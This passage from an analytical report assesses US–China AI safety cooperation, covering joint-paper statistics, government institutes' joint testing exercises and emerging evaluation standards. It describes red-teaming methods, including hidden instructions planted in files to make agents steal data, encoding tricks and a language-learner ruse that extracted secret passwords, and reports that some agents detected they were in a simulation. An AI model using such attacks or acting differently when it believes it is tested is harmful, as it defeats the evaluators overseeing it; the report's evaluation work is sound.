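The Observatory found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. About 30 percent had an author at an American institution and 12 percent an author at a Chinese one. A newer table for 2019 to 2024 lists 11,829 American articles (21 percent) and 6,772 Chinese ones (12 percent).

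The drop in the American share from 30 to 21 percent is most likely due to a change in the underlying data or the method of classifying them between the two editions, so it would be a mistake to read it as an American retreat. Thirty percent of 45,000 is about 13,500 articles, more than the American total in the newer table. That total should have risen, because the newer period replaces 2018, when the field was small, with 2024, when it was much larger. Comparing joint papers across editions would carry the same risk of mistaking a change in the database for a change in behaviour.

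Whether joint papers are gaining or losing share also depends on which country's output they are compared with. Between 2019 and 2024, output of safety articles grew by 66 percent in the United States and by 365 percent in China. If joint papers had grown by 150 percent over the same period, their share of American safety research would have risen by half, while their share of Chinese safety research would have fallen by almost half.

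### Many papers, but fewer than expected

Across AI as a whole, American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). But these two countries also produce the most AI research, so they would have many joint papers even if their researchers had no particular wish to work together.

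Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) tried to correct for this in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*. They took almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and built a network for each year, with links between countries representing their joint papers. They then calculated how strong each link would be if partnerships formed at random, given how many international papers each country wrote and how many partners it had. A pair of countries scores above zero if it has more joint papers than this model predicts and below zero if it has fewer.

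An example from their data shows why the correction is needed. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italian researchers and only 52 with Tunisian ones. But those 52 papers were almost 15 percent of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were about 5 percent of Italy's, so France mattered far more to Tunisian researchers than to Italian ones.

The number of AI papers written jointly by researchers in the United States and China rose between 2000 and 2021, but it stayed below the predicted number, and the gap widened. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they did not have such ties with each other. Gallo and colleagues conclude that the two countries are holding back from working together. That is one possible reading, but the result would be the same if researchers in both countries had found good partners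 elsewhere. The study also covers all AI research, so the pattern for safety research could be different.

Other measures of technology research show the same trend. The Australian analysts calculate collaboration intensity by dividing the number of joint papers by the average of the two countries' total output. Kan and Meghjani wrote in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows* that US–Chinese collaboration has fallen back to its 2005 level by this measure. The turning point came in 2019. About a quarter of China's international collaborations now involve Americans, compared with more than half ten years ago. The data cover more than 7 million papers in 74 fields, most of them outside AI.

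This decline affects how to judge the lists. If joint US–Chinese research is declining in general, a steady number of joint safety papers could be a success, because the number might have fallen without special effort.

Small changes from year to year are unreliable, however. The number of US–Chinese AI papers rose by about 3 percent in 2021, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, but in Stanford University's AI Index it fell that year for the first time since at least 2010, as Tech Monitor reported. A rise of a few percent after Bletchley in one database would therefore be weak evidence that collaboration had grown.

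### A worked example: NeurIPS

The WIRED article has more recent numbers. Its author, Will Knight, used an AI coding tool to search the author lists of NeurIPS papers and checked as many of the results as possible by hand. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024.

The number of joint papers went up by seven, but the conference grew faster, so their share fell:

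- 2024: 134 / 4,497 = 2.98 percent
- 2025: 141 / 5,290 = 2.67 percent

The difference is 0.31 percentage points. If the true rate was the same in both years, the best estimate of it is the combined rate, which is 275 joint papers out of 9,787, or 2.81 percent. For conferences of this size, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how much it would vary by chance) would then be 0.34 points. The observed difference is 0.94 standard errors. A gap at least that large would appear about 35 percent of the time even if nothing had changed, so these figures are no evidence of a decline.

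They don't prove that collaboration was stable either. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.0 percentage point to a rise of 0.3, and a one-point fall would cut the joint share by about a third. The calculation also treats every paper as independent, but one partnership may have written several, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Both conferences took place after Bletchley, so comparing them cannot show what effect the lists had.

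The bigger problem is that the total includes papers on every AI subject. If 2 percent of joint papers are about safety, the Observatory's rate for AI papers in general, then about three of the 141 were safety papers. At three times that rate, there would be eight or nine. The yearly number of joint papers varies by about twelve through chance alone, so joint safety papers could have doubled or disappeared between the two conferences without a detectable change in the total.

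Counting co-authored papers also misses a more common kind of exchange, in which researchers in one country use models built in the other. Knight found that 63 of the papers with American authors used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that 106 of those with Chinese authors made substantial use of Llama, from the American company Meta. A safety team in California can find a flaw in a Chinese model, publish it and help the developers in Hangzhou fix it without writing a joint paper. That isn't follow-through in the sense used here, because the two groups didn't work together, but it might do more for safety than some of the work that counts.

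### Joint reports by name

Some individual works are easier to connect with the lists. Li, in the essay for China Focus, names two policy reports that American and Chinese organisations produced together: *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (August 2024) and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (March 2025). The Carnegie Endowment in Washington and Concordia AI in Beijing worked on both, as did the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group in Britain.

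The first report is about how international reviews of the evidence on AI risk should work. Bucknall and colleagues cite it for its discussion of how the International AI Safety Report could fit together with a UN scientific panel. They place such reviews under shared protocols, so the report fits best under shared practices among the six recurring areas. It also serves the Bletchley signatories' aim of building a common scientific understanding of frontier risks.

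The second report, on AI safety as a public good, is harder to assign to one area of cooperation and is better described as groundwork for the lists. A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it, so each country is tempted to leave the effort to others. Whether AI safety is a public good affects why countries should cooperate at all, and this applies to verification as much as to incident reporting.

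Both reports, like most of Li's other examples, are joint texts, the third grade of follow-through. Li's essay is one of the most optimistic accounts of research cooperation between the two countries, but it mentions no joint experiments. However, Li was writing about governance research and had little reason to look for technical papers from university laboratories.

American and Chinese researchers have almost certainly written experimental safety papers together, since China leads among foreign partners and most research at conferences like NeurIPS involves some kind of experiment. They have also worked together on socially sensitive subjects. Of the 60 papers in that collection with a Chinese author, 13 are joint papers on bias, although the collection goes back to 2015 and bias isn't one of the six areas.

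It is much less likely that these papers are spread evenly over the areas named in the consensus documents. As Bucknall and colleagues describe, academics who want to work with colleagues in a rival state usually have to consider whether the results could be misused and whether the partner has military links. They may also have to check the partner's institution against sanctions lists and the subject against export controls. A study of why a language model gives biased answers should pass these checks fairly easily, while a test of whether it can help someone build a weapon may not. Joint experiments therefore probably cluster in the subjects that worry security officials least, which are not always the ones that worried the people who wrote the documents.

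### Did the lists lead to more joint papers?

The timing gives little reason to credit the lists. China has led among foreign partners since 2017, and the field as a whole was already growing quickly. The number of safety articles rose by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. The Bletchley Declaration came only in November 2023, and researchers need months to write and publish a paper, so the release of ChatGPT a year earlier is a much more likely cause of that jump.

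Researchers also have reasons to work together that don't depend on any declaration. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics may seek out a colleague in a rival country simply for that person's expertise. An American who wanted a strong co-author in safety research could have found one at Tsinghua University. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's table, Tsinghua had 145 highly cited safety articles between 2019 and 2024, more than any other organisation in the world. Carnegie Mellon University came second with 126.

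A test of whether the lists led to more US–Chinese safety papers would compare the number of these papers with their earlier trend, with US–Chinese papers on other AI subjects, and with safety papers that Americans wrote with allies. Suppose US–Chinese safety papers rose by 40 percent over two years. If US–British safety papers rose as much, safety had probably become more popular everywhere. If US–Chinese papers on other AI subjects rose as much, relations between the two research communities had probably improved in general. Only a rise larger than both would suggest that something had specifically encouraged rivals to work on safety, and the lists would be just one possible cause.

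This test could use the Emerging Technology Observatory's dataset, which has yearly counts of joint papers for each pair of countries and treats AI safety as a separate field. But the dataset omits any pair with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, because errors in matching authors to countries could badly distort such small counts. Dividing safety into the six listed areas would probably produce many counts below that threshold. The most recent years are also incomplete. Joint work that began after the Singapore Consensus appeared in mid-2025 might not be published until 2026, and it would take longer to show up fully in the data.

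Citations can also show influence, as they clearly do in the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. It opens with a quotation from the Bletchley Declaration and cites the IDAIS meeting in Venice as a reason for considering verification. But none of its authors gives a Chinese affiliation, so it shows influence among Western researchers and isn't evidence of work between rivals.

The two reports by Carnegie and Concordia AI may be better candidates. The 2024 report discusses a kind of international assessment that governments began to build after Bletchley, and it would have had much less to discuss without that process. The 2025 report uses the phrase "AI safety as a global public good", which is also in the title of the statement that scientists issued in Venice six months earlier. A shared phrase is weaker evidence than a citation, since researchers in this small community also exchange ideas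 in conversation. Robert Trager, Casey Mahoney and Scott Singer, three of the 24 people who wrote the 2024 report, also worked on the paper by Bucknall and colleagues.

Any effect the lists have had on what Americans and Chinese write together is therefore more likely to be in policy reports than in laboratory research. The organisations that produce the reports follow the summits and dialogues closely, and a new declaration gives them something to write about. A university group that studies jailbreaks needs a model, a method and a capable partner, all of which it could have had before the Bletchley summit.

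## Joint model tests by government AI institutes

Government institutes usually need political backing before they work with foreign counterparts, while university researchers can write papers together without it. Joint testing by governments is therefore better evidence than joint papers of whether the lists of cooperation areas had an effect. Members of the Network completed three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, in which several institutes ran agreed tests on the same models and compared results and methods. Each exercise produced new data, so all three count as joint research, the fourth grade of follow-through.

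### The Network and its new name

The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The same group had agreed to the Seoul Statement of Intent six months earlier, except that Kenya has been added and Germany and Italy have no seats of their own.

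At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The remit also narrowed, and the UK AI Security Institute writes in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the Network has "re-focused its work" on the science behind evaluation. Before the change, members had published a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, which Australia and Canada led, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The change made less difference to joint testing, because the testers had always said their main aim was to improve methods.

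American officials describe the Network in more competitive terms. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A Chinese institute is unlikely to join on those terms.

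### November 2024: the same model, different scores

In the weeks before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they wanted to learn how to run a test together. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. GSM8K contains school maths problems, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions with no answer, and MMMLU compares a model's performance in fourteen languages. None of the three measures how dangerous a model is, and the testers knew that the first two were probably too easy for a strong model.

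Technical staff met every week and wrote down their settings. For the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the Americans measured an accuracy of 96.4 percent and the Singaporeans 89.9 percent. The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's figure for the same model rose to 96.2 percent.

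The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for the reading test. The Americans spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and 73.3 with Britain's. This variation is a problem for international risk thresholds. If governments set a threshold of 80 for a more dangerous ability, the same model could exceed it in an American test but not in a British one.

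The American institute ran the language benchmark alone. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples it was given were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other two languages. Members then suggested that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and they took this up in the next exercise.

### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second exercise, which members presented in Paris in February 2025. They wanted to know whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English, and whether another AI model can grade the answers reliably. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the procedure:

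1. The teams took 699 English prompts from three existing datasets. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking.
2. They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages received only part of the set.
3. Singapore put the prompts to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on its testing platform, Moonshot.
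4. A third model acted as judge. It marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted refusals.
5. People at the institutes graded the answers in their own languages. Where they disagreed with the judge, the human grade counted.

Averaged across languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model was which. Scores in other languages were mostly slightly below those in English, within about 10 to 15 percent. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models scored lower in English than in their best other language, one by about 8 percent and the other by about 14 percent.

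The judge model disagreed with the human graders on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest for Japanese (18.9 percent), followed by Telugu (15.0 percent) and Mandarin (10.6 percent). Scarce training data cannot be the whole explanation, since Japanese and Mandarin have more of it than Telugu.

Most disagreements between the judge and the human graders arose when a model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. One prompt was a question about whether a lock of hair from a named man at a given address could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended legal advice. The judge rated this acceptable, but the human graders thought the detail encouraged a breach of privacy.

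Human graders also had difficulties. Canadian staff graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. They found that a prompt involving the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Most languages had few graders, and the results come from a single run of each test. The figures are therefore more useful for designing multilingual tests than for judging how safe either model was.

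*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a smaller cybersecurity part of the testing, which Britain led. British staff ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, trying each puzzle ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for 800 attempts in total. They also ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each. After the trouble with the maths scores, members agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Inspect, a British testing tool. They reported that this saved time when comparing results.

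### July 2025: agents

The third exercise tested agents, in which a language model plans its own steps and uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. The Network published the results in July 2025, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and presented them in nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a false identity. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third kind was innocent but easy to handle badly. For example, one of the tweets the agent had to post contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so an agent that tried to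 send stolen money could do no harm.

Singapore ran two models as agents and recorded each step they took. Two other models then judged the full records, as did human graders at the participating institutes. In the second exercise, the graders could see the judge model's verdicts, and some complained that this could influence them, so this time the organisers hid the verdicts from the graders.

The stronger agent passed an average of about 46 percent of the tasks, ranging from 33 to 57 percent across languages. The weaker one averaged about 23 percent. A fail did not always mean that the agent had done harm, so these rates are less alarming than they look next to those of the earlier exercise. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to get a tool to work, and in English about 30 percent of innocent tasks failed in execution. Some agents detected that they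 were in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict what they would do with real money.

Automated grading was less reliable for agents than for conversation. One automated judge disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. If an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, human graders failed it for what it had already done, while some judges passed it because it had not finished the task.

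In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two further models on Cybench and on 79 tasks from another benchmark, Intercode. They gave each model ten attempts per task and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting did. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, brought almost no extra successes, and going from five attempts to ten reduced uncertainty only a little. These findings could save other testers money, although they may not hold for the much stronger agents of late 2026.

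The published accounts differ on one result. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E's performance but did not affect Model F's. The summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports the opposite. The full report supports its version with a graph and a statistical analysis, so the labels are probably swapped in the summary.

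### Who did the testing

Network membership shows little about who did the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists each institute's role in all three exercises, based on the published records. The table summarizes its findings. The records of the first exercise name only its three leaders, though other members gave some input.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
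|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests |
| United States | Led, ran tests | Input on cybersecurity analysis | Not listed |
| Japan | Not named | Co-led, ran tests | Translation, grading |
| Australia | Not named | Ran tests | Ran tests |
| France | Not named | Supplied a benchmark, grading | New tasks, ran tests |
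| South Korea | Not named | Translation, grading | Ran tests |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Input on analysis | Ran tests |
| Canada | Not named | Translation, grading | Translation, grading |
| Kenya | Not named | Grading | New tasks, translation, grading |

The American role shrank quickly. The full reports on the second and third exercises do not list the United States as a participant, although the February 2025 summary credits it with some analysis. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* states that ten countries took part, but each full report lists nine participants, counting the EU as one.

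The United States stayed in the Network, however. American officials attended the directors' meeting in July 2025 and hosted the one in San Diego that December. The United States is not listed as a participant in the third exercise, but the cybersecurity testers used CAISI's version of Cybench. The timing of its absence from the list fits the change of administration in January 2025, but CAISI may also have had other priorities for its staff.

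Adan and colleagues are more concerned about Kenya. Kenyan staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Those tools were among the least reliable in Kiswahili, the language the Kenyans knew best. Canada had a similar role in both exercises, so national wealth doesn't fully explain who got to run models. It's also unclear from the records whether either country wanted a larger part. Still, the institutes that ran the models gained most of the testing capacity from the exercises, which matters if joint testing is meant to help more countries test for themselves.

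### Singapore and South Korea test for leaks

In the third exercise, agents had trouble with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, so the Singaporean and South Korean institutes decided to study this together. They published a first round in January 2026, in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times on three models, 660 runs in total. People checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the automated judge on 6 to 7 percent of the points about whether the agent had done the job correctly. On safety, they disagreed 18 percent of the time.

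The institutes then revised the design and ran 12 scenarios, six from each side. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports them in full. In one scenario, an assistant must arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. Its notes also mention that its employer is considering suing the other company. A safe agent reminds its colleagues about the possible lawsuit but leaves it out of the message to the other company.

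The two institutes used the same scenarios, agent models, judge model and scoring criteria, but each built its own testing software. The exercise is therefore a replication, which is rare in AI testing. The table shows the percentage of runs in which an agent met every criterion for correctness or for safety. It excludes runs that reached a cap on steps or messages, or that gave the judge nothing to assess.

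| Scenarios | Agent | Fully correct, Singapore's runs | Fully correct, Korea's runs | Fully safe, Singapore's runs | Fully safe, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 38.3 | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Singapore's six | C | 50.0 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| Korea's six | A | 71.4 | 70.0 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| Korea's six | B | 74.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
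| Korea's six | C | 65.4 | 50.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 |

Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce scores with separate software, but their figures on full safety are more encouraging. The institutes' results differ by at most 7.5 points, and with 50 to 60 runs behind each figure, gaps of that size could easily be chance. In the first round the corresponding gaps were 11 to 22 points, although the institutes were testing a different mix of models. The widest gap in the second round is in correctness. On Singapore's scenarios, Agent B scored 58.3 percent in Singapore's runs and 35.0 percent in Korea's. That gap is probably too large to be chance, but the two set-ups differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference caused it.

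The results also show why testers should score competence and safety separately. When Singapore ran its scenario about a delayed delivery, two of the agents met every correctness criterion in every run, but neither was fully safe in any run.

### A contest with Chinese participants

Chinese participants have taken part in Singapore's red teaming challenges. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, held the first in November 2024. In it, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, including China, looked for biased stereotypes in language models, according to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

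The second challenge took place in January 2026, with more than 80 people from partner institutes in 14 countries. Concordia AI chose the Chinese team, and Japan's AI safety institute chose the Japanese one. No American institute took part, and representatives of the Network came only as observers. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes seven simulated applications, each containing hidden text that participants tried to extract. They had three hours, split evenly between English versions and versions in a language of their region.

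Attacks generally worked better in the regional languages than in English. Tricks that exploit how a model breaks text into pieces, such as asking for a secret in encoded form, succeeded in 53 percent of attempts in the regional languages and 22 percent in English. Appeals to politeness or authority were less successful in the regional languages, at 26 percent compared with 38 percent in English. In one case, Cambodian participants told an application in Khmer that they were learning the language and asked it to teach them the word that solved the puzzle, and it gave them the password. An attempt in English had failed, but it had used a different approach, so language may not have been the only reason. Participants also attacked the same seven applications in both languages, so practice may have helped them in whichever language they used second.

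Of these tests, the challenge came closest to including both China and American allies, but it was a weak form of joint work. IMDA and a Singaporean company, Terra Systems, wrote the report. The participants competed for prizes, and the rules forbade them to collaborate. Concordia AI is an independent organisation, so its presence does not show that the Chinese government was willing to test models with other governments.

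### Is evaluation the area with the most follow-through?

Among allies, evaluation is arguably the area with the most follow-through. The institutes produced joint data in three exercises, and Singapore and South Korea later replicated each other's work. The American and British institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Others have begun to use the results. In its 2026 brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, cites joint testing led by Singapore as an example of how safety training can be less effective in languages other than English.

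The institutes' exercises provide no follow-through between rivals. Australian and Canadian staff handled the Mandarin and Cantonese answers in the second exercise, and every model that the Network has named came from an American or French company. For most of the period, there is not even evidence that the United States worked closely with its allies, since it led only the first exercise. Government testing therefore does not support Li's argument that research cooperation between Washington and Beijing survived the freeze.

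The Bletchley and Seoul texts responded to the risks of frontier models, but the institutes' joint tests mostly covered maths problems, everyday crime, fraud and data leaks. Only the cybersecurity tests came near the most severe dangers. This was a reasonable way to start, because teams that cannot agree on a maths score are not ready to agree on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But governments have learned less together about catastrophic risks than the amount of joint testing suggests.

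Joint testing has also slowed. The three exercises appeared within about eight months, and Adan and colleagues found no later one up to October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members meeting in Seoul in July 2026 completed written guidance and planned more, with particular attention to agents. They did not announce a fourth exercise. A regular programme of tests might have qualified for the fifth grade, a shared procedure, but three exercises followed by more than a year without another do not qualify.

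### How much of this came from Seoul?

Within evaluation, joint testing shows the clearest link between a step named in a consensus document and later joint work. In May 2024, leaders meeting in Seoul listed sharing or jointly creating evaluations and data sets among their possible steps. Within ten months, institutes from most of the same countries had translated thousands of prompts, and Singapore had put the datasets online for others to use.

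However, some of this work was planned before the Seoul summit. The American and British governments had already signed a memorandum on AI safety, and their institutes planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Their test of Llama that autumn closely fits this description. The two governments presented the memorandum as following up commitments made at Bletchley, so the Bletchley summit may deserve part of the credit that Seoul receives.

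The wider membership that followed Seoul changed the tests. The American and British institutes alone probably would not have tested Telugu or Swahili, or used fraud tasks written by Kenyan officials. Each exercise after the first also built on the previous one. Trouble with Yoruba and Swahili led to the multilingual tests, the testers applied their lessons about graders to the work on agents, and the agents' mistakes with private data led to the Singapore–Korea study. The Network gave these teams a reason to keep meeting. Singapore's red teaming challenges are less closely connected to Seoul, since IMDA opened the first one two weeks before the Network's founding meeting.

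## Have shared evaluation standards emerged?

The first joint tests taught the institutes that two careful teams can give the same model the same questions and report different scores. A shared standard ought to prevent this, but people use the word "standard" for four things that carry very different weight:

1. Shared vocabulary: each side knows what the other means by a term.
2. Agreed good practice: experts or officials recommend the same way of working, and anyone may ignore them.
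3. Formal standard: a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adopts a text through a set procedure.
4. Applied standard: evaluators, companies or regulators use it in their normal work.

A standard reaches the top grade of follow-through, a shared procedure, only if evaluators apply it. A procedure doesn't have to become a formal standard first, since evaluators can adopt the same software without waiting for a committee. Most of what has appeared since 2024 is vocabulary or good practice. The United States and its allies have detailed guidance on testing, while American and Chinese experts have parallel definitions of some terms and a set of broad principles for agents.

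### Eight practices and five open questions

In February 2026 the Network published eight practices for automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's account, members agreed that evaluators should:

- set a clear objective before they test anything;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
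- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and test under realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures.

These practices are so general that few evaluators would object to any of them, but that also makes the list little help to someone designing a test. The practice on languages is most clearly linked to joint work, because members had found weaker safeguards outside English in their own exercises. NIST called the consensus preliminary and noted that it reflected American efforts, including a draft guide to benchmark testing that NIST had just opened for public comment.

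Members left five harder questions open. Should every evaluation start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured trait could lead to real harm? What should an evaluator with little money or time do first? Which methods and results should stay private? How flexible should report templates be? And how should evaluators test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, when most methods are for the model alone?

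### The July guidance

Five months later, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a 20-page guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models, and mainly covers using existing questions to test what a model can do.

| Stage | What the evaluator should do |
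|---|---|
| Set the objective | Explain the reason for the test, define the ability it should measure, and justify the choice of tasks |
| Choose the tests | Survey public benchmarks, read some of the questions, and check whether they are too easy, too hard or likely to be in the model's training data |
| Design the protocol | Fix the scoring rules, match prompts and settings to the objective, and weigh the number of questions against the cost |
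| Bring out the model's ability | Adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report the score on another |
| Write the code | Number each version, build it from interchangeable parts and document known limitations |
| Run the test | Start small, then keep full logs with the model version, provider and settings |
| Look for errors | Read transcripts, watch for cheating and for signs that the model knows it is in a test, and compare the scores with published ones |

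The most specific instruction is to use separate questions for tuning and for the final result. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the best score on the same questions, part of that score is luck. Members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. As a starting point, they suggest using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final result.

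This protection makes results less precise. On a benchmark of 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for experiments, 146 for tuning and 50 for the result. If the model answers 70 percent of the 50 correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin is about 13 points either way. With all 200 questions, the margin would be about 6 points. Two institutes that followed the rule but held back different questions would differ by 10 points or more over a quarter of the time by chance. The problem shrinks with larger benchmarks, and members recognise that the number of questions matters more than the percentages assigned to each use.

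The guide would have prevented only some of the problems in the first joint exercise. Members want evaluators to score answers the same way every time, which would have removed one cause of the gap in the maths scores. But members allow prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find a model's best performance, so the gaps in the reading scores could recur. With the records members recommend, evaluators could at least find out why their results differed.

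The guide does not cover several of the most important kinds of test: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of a model's tendencies (as opposed to its abilities), and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. It also does not explain how to interpret results. The second and third joint exercises were about safeguards and agents, so the members' common guidance does not yet include much of what they learned together.

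The questions from February also remain open. Members still don't know what evaluators with few resources should do first, and they now ask whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice. They still can't measure a model's awareness of being tested when its output doesn't reveal it. Three institutes have published answers, which the UK AI Security Institute summarises. France's institute would start from the decision the result will inform, and would run light tests first. Canada's favours openness but would withhold sensitive data sets and details of jailbreaks. Singapore's would test whole systems in realistic settings and combine several kinds of grading. None of these is a Network position, and none of the members' papers in that summary covers risk models or report templates.

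The guide ranks as agreed good practice on the four-level scale, and nobody checks whether evaluators follow it. As follow-through, it is a joint text, but a more useful one than most because it contains procedures and numbers that earlier texts lacked. It also fits the plan ministers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to work together on guidelines for safety testing. Members built the guide on the NIST draft and refer readers to that draft at almost every stage, so the American institute has had much more influence on the written guidance than on the recent tests.

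### Ten principles for agents

China is not in the Network, but Chinese experts contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has a companion report on agents. For that report, Bengio and colleagues compared government frameworks, mainly from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, with the published practices of companies such as OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Huawei. Where several sources had independently reached the same recommendation, they took this as a sign of convergence. They arrived at ten principles, and they judge some to be much more settled than others:

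| Principle | What it means | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent gets only the permissions its current task needs | Among the clearest areas of agreement, but not yet an enforceable rule |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted and for whom | Frameworks are converging, and large cloud companies already offer it |
| Auditability | Tamper-evident logs allow people to reconstruct what the agent did | Regulators are converging on a common baseline |
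| Validated deployment | Developers test the agent and release it in stages | Fewer established methods than for design |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands hidden instructions and compromised tools | An emerging priority |
| Multi-agent stability | Errors do not spread or build up among agents | One of the newest principles, with much research still to do |
| Runtime assurance | Monitors detect an agent that has drifted from its tested behaviour | Taking shape |
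| Interruptibility | People can stop the agent and, where possible, undo its actions | Wide agreement on the need, with methods still developing |
| Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted | Well established in rules, but existing methods of explanation are limited for agents |
| Human oversight | People review high-stakes or irreversible actions | Still developing, partly because users who see too many requests approve them without reading |

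Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and see less convergence than on older AI risks. The mature principles mostly come from ordinary computer security, where engineers had working tools before AI agents existed. The weakest areas are groups of interacting agents and the supply chain of outside tools and data that agents depend on.

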